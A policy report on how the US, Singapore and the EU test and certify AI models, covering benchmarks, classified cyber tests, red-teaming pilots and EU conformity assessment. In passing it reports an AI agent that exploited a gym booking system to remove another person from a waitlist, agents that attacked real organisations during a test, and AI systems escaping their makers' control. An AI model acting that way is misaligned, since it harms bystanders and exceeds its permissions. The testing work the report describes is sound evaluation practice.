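| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
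| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

DeepSeek's V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but fell far behind it in hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs. Two of the weak results came from tests whose questions are not public: PortBench, which the centre built, and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Developers can't easily train a model on such questions, so leaked questions in public tests might explain part of the gap between DeepSeek's figures and the centre's. They can't explain all of it, because V4 also did badly on the hacking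 challenges, which came from an existing training platform. DeepSeek had also chosen which benchmarks to report, while the centre had committed to its set before seeing the results.

To turn nine scores into one, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

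pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The odds of success are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a fixed gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28 points. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

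Other choices make the comparison more trustworthy. Because the weights were public, the centre could run the model on rented processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. It ran the agent tasks in Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The "eight months behind" figure is an average that hides large differences between fields. The method gives each model a single ability score, so it cannot show that V4 is nearly as good as the best model at mathematics and much worse at hacking. Each field has equal weight, and hacking had only one benchmark. The centre tested V4 on some of that benchmark's challenges and estimated its results on the rest. It also set a limit of about a million tokens, in a weighted count, on the hacking challenges, while McFadyen and colleagues found that cybersecurity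 scores keep rising well past the usual limits. The figures therefore compare what the models do with a modest number of tokens, which is more useful to a business choosing a supplier than to an official worried about a foreign intelligence service.

V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

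### Guidance for other testers

The centre noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token budgets. Measurement institutes exist to resolve such disagreements, and NIST has started to issue voluntary guidance on this one. In early 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about running automated benchmarks, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains.

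NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is an estimate of performance on the wider population of similar questions, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Suppose the electricity chatbot answers 291 of 300 billing questions correctly. If it always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 97%. If the 300 questions are a random sample of what customers ask, its generalized accuracy is also estimated at 97%, but with a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03 / 300), or about one percentage point, and a 95% margin of about two points either way. The chatbot's generalized accuracy could therefore fall short of a 96% requirement even though its benchmark accuracy meets it.

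NIST recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their figures, and it favours generalized linear mixed models where they are suitable. A mixed model treats each question's difficulty as a draw from a wider population, estimates how much difficulty varies, and includes that variation in the margin of error. The DeepSeek evaluation used a closely related method. Mixed models give more precise estimates if the evaluator specifies them correctly, but misleading ones otherwise.

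The newest draft concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. A benchmark can show that a model answers questions about growing a virus, but not whether a novice with the model gets further in a laboratory than a novice with a search engine. NIST lists the lack of such human comparisons among the open problems in AI measurement. The centre published its draft on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

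Measuring uplift takes many people and a lot of time. Suppose 20% of novices succeed at a task alone and 30% succeed with the model. A trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. By the time a tester has recruited and supervised nearly 600 volunteers, the developer may have released another model.

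NIST also worked with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices came out in October 2026, as gHale reports in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), and apply particularly to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. They are meant for incidents like AISI's, in which agents attacked real organisations during a test.

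### Purchasing and an open testbed

Federal purchasing gives the centre one way to influence suppliers without a new law. The centre has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through USAi, a federal platform for commercial models. NIST lists the agreement among the centre's work. Taylor's argument that purchasing is the government's fastest tool applies here, because a supplier that ignores voluntary guidance may still want federal customers. The memorandum would matter more if a bad result stopped a purchase, but it covers only "support" for evaluations.

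A separate part of NIST, its Information Technology Laboratory, runs the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. Developers submit a model, and NIST runs it in a closed environment on data the developers have never seen, so that nobody can train for the test. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks have models interpret images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and evaluations were due to begin in August 2026. Organisations can also contribute data and, in return, see how leading models compare on their own problem.

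Anyone who accepts the rules can take part in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), and NIST promises to publish the results. AITE starts with a handful of models and tasks and is meant to grow through four phases. NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a result is not an endorsement. For an ordinary buyer, a good blind test of a narrow task may be more useful than a frontier evaluation, because it is closer to the job the system will do. But participation is voluntary, so a supplier with a poor product can stay away.

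### The classified cyber test

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a second system alongside the centre's. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with others.

The first was to create a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting CISA, the White House's cyber and science advisers and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

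The second was to design a voluntary framework for developers. It works in this order.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
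3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore wait longer. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as a power company, use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers have the same model. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

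An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final version also added the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials the lead agencies must consult. The government's measurement experts are therefore consulted on the benchmark's design but do not run it.

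It makes sense for the NSA to run this test, because its staff know how real attacks work and it has the same reasons as AISI to keep hacking tests private. But a classified threshold cannot serve as a standard, because outside testers cannot see it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the process as one "against which industry may assess their models", though developers learn only as much about the threshold as officials choose to tell them. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so testing for biological and chemical risks is left to the centre's unclassified work and whatever other agencies do.

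By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, so a developer can skip the whole process. The government can still restrict models under other laws. That same month, the Commerce Department cited national security when it made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. So even if a company volunteers a model for testing, the government can restrict the company's sales under rules that have no published connection to any test.

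### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, roughly on the order's timetable, but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The benchmark and the rules for using it were now both secret. Outsiders therefore can't check what a developer agrees to, how officials choose trusted partners, or whether every company gets the same terms. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, so the choice of partners is open to favouritism.

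Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents, as *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in early September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. None of this proves that anyone has manipulated a test. The case for classifying hacking tasks is strong, but it does not obviously extend to the procedure for submitting a model.

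### Which publications stopped

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre could still test models and share results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

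Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to ask that publication resume. His letter, which his office released on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), stressed the value of the centre's warnings about Chinese models.

The centre resumed its evaluations of Chinese models. On 17 July it published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged the open-weight model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. On 23 July it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with AISI. It then published a report on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released on 14 August, followed by the October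 practices and the November draft on uplift.

The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre never stopped publishing guidance for long. It published no evaluations for eleven weeks, between the DeepSeek report of 1 May and the GLM-5.2 report of 17 July, and less than six of those weeks came after the Journal's story. The missing reports are those about American models, since all three evaluations since June concern Chinese models and include American ones only for comparison.

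The lack of published evaluations of American models predates the June instruction. On NIST's list of the centre's output, the latest evaluation of an American model for its own sake is a joint test with the British institute from before the 2025 change of name. It's unclear whether officials exempted Chinese models in June or relented in July. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre was to publish evaluations of Chinese models, as NIST noted when it released an earlier study of DeepSeek in 2025. The centre seems to have had no matching instruction about American ones.

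An American hospital can therefore read federal testers' assessment of a Chinese model it will probably never buy, but not their findings on the American model it uses. It has to turn to AISI in London for a government account of how well OpenAI's best models can break into networks.

### Ten million dollars and a line to the White House

The Associated Press found that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre cannot block a release, which makes it less surprising that OpenAI has asked for it to have more money and support.

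Leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and pushed him out after four days. SAN attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. A centre in this condition would probably struggle to compete with AI companies for staff.

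The White House has meanwhile become more involved in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April, and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

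Critics fear that politics could now affect findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons, or that officials could soften those findings to please the industry. Others reply that being near the president gives a tiny division of the Commerce Department more prominence and perhaps more money. This reply deserves some weight, as it does for AISI, which has also moved closer to the head of government.

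But AISI arrived there with a large budget and a habit of publishing, and CAISI has neither. Cairncross's position is also awkward, because he reportedly helped to order the pause in publication, the NSA's director must consult him on which models to designate, and his office refused to release the framework's documents. If the centre found something embarrassing about a favoured company's model, he could be the one to decide whether to publish it. More money would help the centre test more models, but the public would benefit only if someone outside the White House could also release the results.

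### Auditors first, standards later

On 29 September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump and leading AI companies then agreed to voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, that rely on neither the centre nor the NSA. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

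On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, is not one of the six.

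The auditors will therefore start a month before the minimum standards are settled. They can use that time to learn how a company works, but they cannot yet report that it meets the standards. The companies will also choose their auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in ordinary certification, but without the accreditation that is supposed to limit it. An audit of internal controls, like a management-system certificate, may show that someone is responsible for testing a model without showing how the model behaves.

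## Singapore: public toolkits and accredited private testers

Since October 2026, Singapore has had an official list of firms competent to test AI applications. The American companies that agreed to hire outside auditors have no such list to choose from. Singapore's list is the newest part of a system in which the state writes the test methods and gives away the software, while private firms do most of the testing. Britain and the United States have concentrated on frontier models, but Singapore has put more of its effort into the products that companies build on top of them, such as a hospital's summarising tool or an airport's chatbot.

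The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for telecoms, media and the digital economy, writes the guidance. Its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, maintains the software, runs the testing programmes and accredits the testers. The government announced the Foundation in June 2023, as TechNode Global's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) reports. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, testing methods were still at an early stage, and IMDA wanted help from experts around the world. Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, which tests models both on its own and with other countries' institutes.

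### AI Verify: eleven principles, three technical tests

IMDA released AI Verify in May 2022 for an international pilot, which attracted interest from more than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM. AI Verify combines a checklist based on 11 principles of AI governance with software that runs technical tests.

The software tests only three of the principles: fairness, robustness and explainability. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will repay. The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups, such as men and women. The robustness test alters the input slightly to see whether the predictions stay accurate. The explainability test estimates how much each piece of information, such as income or postcode, contributed to a prediction.

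AI Verify uses only process checks for the other eight principles: transparency, repeatability, safety, security, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and social and environmental well-being. The company answers questions about its procedures and provides documents as evidence. One item under safety recommends that organisations "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms". A company can satisfy it by showing that it ran the tests, even if the results were poor. AI Verify therefore has much the same weakness as a management-system certificate. It is also a self-assessment, so no outsider has to look at the answers.

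IMDA states that AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. The original software also could not test generative AI, which became a serious gap when ChatGPT appeared six months later. IMDA extended the checklist to generative AI in 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *News*. It also worked with NIST to map the checklist onto the American guide to managing AI risks, so companies operating in both countries can reuse their work.

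### Moonshot and the Starter Kit

Project Moonshot, which the AI Verify Foundation released in 2024, is free software for testing language models and the applications built on them. The Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how a tester connects Moonshot to an application with an access key, picks a set of tests and runs them. Like AISI's Inspect, Moonshot does not determine which tests an application needs or what score is good enough.

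IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary guidance on choosing tests. IMDA published a draft in May 2025, took comments from more than 60 companies and issued version 1.0 in January 2026. The draft covered four risks, and version 1.0 adds a fifth, bias in decision making.

IMDA recommends first testing the whole application as a user would experience it. Testers can then examine its components, particularly if the results are disappointing. The components include filters that block unsuitable questions or answers, and the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

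| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Components to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions within the application's subject, and questions outside it that it should not answer by inventing something | The step that looks up documents for the model to use |
| Bias in decision making | Comparing outcomes across groups; changing one attribute of a person to see whether the decision changes | Model, system prompt, input filters |
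| Undesirable content | What kinds of content appear, how often and how easily; whether the application refuses too much | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | What kinds of sensitive data leak, how often and how easily; whether the application refuses too much | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attacks typed by the user, and attacks hidden in material that the application reads | Input and output filters, system prompt |

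The checks for excessive refusal matter because an application that refused every request would never leak a secret or insult anyone.

IMDA does not set a general pass mark. Each organisation chooses its own threshold before it tests, since a tool for medical diagnosis has to be more accurate than one that handles general enquiries. That is reasonable, but two companies with very different error rates could both truthfully say they had met the Starter Kit's baseline. A buyer would need to ask for the threshold as well as the result.

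The kit also lists ten public benchmarks for common situations. Six were still in development in January 2026, including IMDA's own tests for knowledge of Singapore's law and for content that is harmful or illegal there. IMDA lists none for bias or data leakage, because what counts as fair or secret depends on the application.

In October 2026 IMDA added a second kit, for AI agents. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). A test that checked only whether the user got a place might have recorded a success. Testers who follow the new kit also check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. The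 method has four steps: identifying the risks, designing the tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*).

Singapore is trying to turn this guidance into an international standard. It has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the proposed standard as building on AI Verify and the Starter Kit. If other countries adopt it, their testers will use methods that began as Singapore's voluntary guidelines.

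### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

Much of the Starter Kit came from practical experience in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the Foundation ran between February and May 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were in Singapore, and the others came from eight other jurisdictions.

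AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists the pairings. The 17 applications included a tool that drafts emails for Standard Chartered's wealth managers, a coding assistant, an assistant for investigating money laundering, and an office assistant at HTX, the technology agency that serves Singapore's police. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff, and 12 kept a person in the loop.

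The deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by harmful content and breaches of existing industry rules. Testing for each concern required a way to measure it. MIND Interview, whose software screens job candidates, chose the impact ratio. This is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If it recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

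Even a familiar measure could cause confusion. Testers often score an application for "faithfulness" to its source documents, which can mean either that the documents support its answer or only that they do not contradict it. If a chatbot invents a closing time when its documents give none, it fails under the first meaning but passes under the second.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding or generating suitable test data, which was the most common problem. Few had enough old records, and ready-made benchmarks did not cover questions about a company's internal documents. Five pairs had trouble with slow or limited access to the application, and five with confidentiality. Most testers used a language model to grade the answers, since people could not read them all, and then needed busy human experts to check the grader. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four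 weeks, and most ran only a few hundred test cases.

Changi Airport's chatbot had a much larger test, in which PRISM Eval, a Paris company, sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts. A language model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that no accepted threshold existed for a "sufficiently robust" public-service chatbot, so the airport had to judge the results by its own expectations.

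The pilot also produced some evidence that testers themselves need checking. In a guest article in the main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, the airport's other tester, writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. The correct figure is about 92,000, assuming the prompts are independent. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

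### Testing a hospital's summaries

One pairing was between Changi General Hospital, a public hospital, and SoftServe, a consulting company. The hospital had an application that read the reports from a patient's colonoscopy and tissue examination, wrote a summary, and recommended follow-up under American clinical guidelines. The hospital eventually wanted to use the application at scale without someone checking every summary.

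**Risk.** The application might get a fact wrong, such as the number of polyps, or recommend follow-up that departs from the guidelines. Either could harm a patient. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source metric but was not sure the scores matched doctors' judgment. A general metric like this may weight every fact equally, even though a wrong polyp count could make the whole summary useless.

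**Metric.** SoftServe replaced the single score with separate checks. The hospital changed its prompt so that the application also returned eight key facts in a fixed format. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past reports, and SoftServe wrote the guidelines out as computer code. Its scripts could then check four things:

1. whether the application's facts matched the experts' facts;
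2. whether its recommendation matched the experts' recommendation;
3. whether its facts were consistent with one another, since a patient with no adenomas (a type of polyp) cannot have a largest adenoma;
4. whether its recommendation followed from its own facts under the guidelines.

The scores are confidential, but AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes some of what the testers learned. Extracting the facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than asking for them all at once. The application also sometimes reached the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because different facts can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendations would have missed those errors, and the same mistake might change the advice for another patient.

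The sample was small for a tool that might run without human checks. Even if the application had made no mistakes on 100 reports, the hospital could not have ruled out an error rate of up to about 3 in 100. SoftServe suggested validating 1,000 examples to predict accuracy in real use. The team also did not get round to checking whether the experts' answers were consistent with the guidelines, so some of the application's apparent errors could have been the experts' errors.

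The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time, which is very little for what the hospital learned. The case study describes the method well enough for another hospital to copy it, but doesn't report how accurate the application was.

Other case studies give just as little detail about test results. The testing firm AIDX ran 680 attacks on a Malaysian customer-service chatbot by applying ten attack methods to each of 68 sensitive prompts. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) shows the outcome in a chart of "disguised" results.

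### The Sandbox

In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The Sandbox is mainly a matching service rather than a computing environment. The Foundation introduces a deployer to a tester, and the tester runs the tests on its own systems or the deployer's.

AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the terms of the sandbox. IMDA and the Foundation charge nothing for guidance or introductions. The tester may charge the deployer, particularly after doing one test for free, and IMDA was working on paying part of that fee. Results stay between the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks to share them. Regulators may observe unless a participant keeps them out. Nobody issues a certificate. In return, participants publish their methods, difficulties and effort in a set format, without the results.

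Some of the applications tested in the Sandbox are sensitive. The case study *Chatbot for Children and Youths* describes AIDX's test of a chatbot that gives early emotional support to children. *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes Knovel Engineering's test of a voice chatbot that medical students use to practise talking to patients. The AI Verify Foundation also lists a test of AI agents for a property company.

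### Accrediting the testers

Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to accredit testing firms. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced one in May 2026, as GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports. The Foundation launched the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October and named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

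A company can apply for accreditation if it sells technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. Selling only a testing product is not enough. Applying is free, and accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again. The short term suits a field where testing methods can go out of date within a year.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* divides the assessment into two parts. To assess the service, the Foundation takes the specific kinds of testing that a firm says it can do and checks those claims against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. To assess the company, it looks at four things:

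- its track record, along with a commitment to do business in Singapore;
- whether its finances are sustainable;
- whether it has the capacity to do the work;
- whether its real abilities match the business it declares.

The programme is partly industrial policy. A firm's commitment to do business in Singapore is unrelated to how well it tests, and the Foundation also offers accredited firms introductions to customers.

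The Foundation decides which firms to accredit, and its published terms name no outside assessor and give no pass mark. UKAS, by contrast, assesses laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and is itself reviewed by its foreign counterparts. The Foundation's terms do not mention that standard and instead cite a guideline from the Foundation's parent. A foreign regulator might accept the Foundation's accreditation, but there is no agreement to recognise it.

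All five firms also appear on the pilot's list of testers, so the Foundation had been able to see how they work, which is better evidence than an application form. But it had also spent a year or more promoting the firms it was judging, and it needed some of them to succeed for the programme to have any members.

A firm's accreditation provides little information about any product it has tested. Ng stressed that a firm is accredited only for particular kinds of testing, AsiaOne reports. Under the terms, a test covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It excludes later updates, newly emerging risks and problems that arise when the product connects to other companies' systems. If an accredited firm tests the electricity chatbot for leaks of customer data in October and the developer swaps the underlying model in November, the test, however competent, covers a product the utility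 no longer uses. The utility also has no evidence about whether the chatbot gives wrong tariffs, because nobody tested for that. The Foundation leaves it to the buyer to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### What the state saves and what it misses

This model's main attraction is that it needs few public employees. Private firms supply the engineers and usually their own testing platforms, and deployers supply the data and experts. Unlike AISI, IMDA also doesn't need OpenAI's or Anthropic's permission, because the testers examine an application with the consent of the organisation that runs it.

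Using many testers also makes it easier to cover many kinds of product. The pilot reached ten industries in about three months. A single public laboratory would struggle to learn enough about colonoscopy guidelines, investment advice and Malaysian religious sensitivities to test products in all three areas. A private market can divide that work among firms, and accreditation could help a small, capable firm win customers who would otherwise choose a better-known one.

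But only companies that want a test use this market. The pilot's deployers were willing to let outside testers attack their products, and most kept a person in the loop. A careless company with an unsupervised chatbot has less reason to volunteer, and the programme gives IMDA no power to require a test.

Testers also face a conflict of interest when deployers pay them, because a deployer can choose a more lenient tester next time and the tester may want repeat business. ISO/IEC 17065 requires ordinary certifiers to manage this conflict, but the Foundation's published criteria, which cover a tester's finances and capacity, do not mention its independence from clients.

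The secrecy of the test results seems to be the most serious weakness, because it leaves the state as well as the public uninformed. In the pilot, IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see any results, so they learned a lot about how to test applications but little about how often applications fail. Without failure rates, IMDA cannot tell whether the problems testers find are rare or routine, or whether the Starter Kit's recommended tests catch the failures that later hurt people. When an application does badly, its deployer decides whether to fix it, withdraw it or keep using it, and a regulator may never hear about it.

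Keeping test results private made sense at the start, because few banks or hospitals would have joined a pilot if a bad score could go straight to their regulator. But the Foundation could collect anonymous results and publish failure rates for each type of risk, at little cost and without exposing any participant.

The government could also use its own purchasing to require testing. Changi General Hospital and HTX, both public bodies, volunteered for the pilot. If such bodies required an accredited test of every AI application they bought, and the right to read the full results, suppliers to the state could no longer opt out of testing, and officials would start to see the failures.

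## The European Union: certification by law

Singapore's testing programmes are voluntary, but the European Union has made assessment a legal duty. Under its AI Act, in force since August 2024, the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it and puts its own name on it) must show that the system meets legal requirements before selling it. For some systems, an outside assessor must agree. No provider has had to do this yet. In July 2026, days before most of these duties were to begin, the EU postponed them until December 2027 or later because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

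### Product safety law applied to AI

The EU has long regulated lifts, toys and medical devices by setting broad safety requirements in law and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. The manufacturer shows that its product complies, with help from an outside assessor if the product is risky enough, and puts the CE mark on it. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order them off the market.

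The AI Act copies this arrangement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, document its design, keep logs, give users instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act gives no figures for these levels, so a laboratory has little to test against until a standard sets them.

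Most high-risk systems are classed that way because their use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Under the articles reproduced in *CHAPTER III*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman, an AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. Software that reads hospital scans can qualify this way. The electricity company's billing chatbot is not high-risk on either ground, so it needs no assessment, though it must tell customers that they are talking to an AI.

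### Who checks which system

Under the Act's internal control procedure, the provider assesses its own system, and no outsider has to look at it before it goes on sale. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for the product, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the work. The notified body audits the provider's quality management and examines the documentation. It can see the training and test data when it needs to, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can demand access to the model only when other means have failed. For the uses in Annex III, its certificate lasts at most four years.

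The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rules on which route applies, although its paragraph on products predates the July amendment.

| System | Route | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards applied in full | Provider's choice | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | Notified body procedure | A notified body that the provider picks |
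| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | Notified body procedure | The market surveillance authority |
| Hiring, education, credit, benefits and the other listed uses | Internal control | The provider |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | The procedure in the product's own law | Often a notified body |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers.

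So for most uses on the list, "certification by law" means that the seller declares its own system compliant. Someone rejected by a hiring tool can't assume that an independent expert examined the tool. The Commission may extend the notified body procedure to these uses, but it must consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity. A shortage of assessors could keep self-assessment in place even where it works badly.

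For products, the assessment required by the product's own law also covers the AI requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, confirms that adding AI to a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers who apply harmonised standards assess their own products. These manufacturers keep that option if they also apply standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

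### A face-search system, step by step

Suppose a football stadium wants to use software that spots banned fans by comparing faces in recorded video with a database of known people. Data protection law might separately rule this out, but under the AI Act the software is a remote biometric identification system, which puts it in the biometrics group. That group excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock.

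The company works through Article 43 in this order.

1. It checks whether harmonised standards cover the Act's requirements for the system. If there are none, it looks for common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can write itself.
2. If it has applied these in full, it chooses between internal control and a notified body.
3. If they don't exist, or it has applied only some of them, it must use a notified body.
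4. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the company needs a notified body for the restricted part.

With the standards available in December 2026, a company that makes a biometric system would have to use an outside assessor. The only standard with legal effect concerns quality management, and none yet covers accuracy or human oversight. Once the full set exists, a company that follows it will not need an outside assessor. The EU will require less independent assessment of biometric systems as its standards become more complete, which makes the quality of those standards more important.

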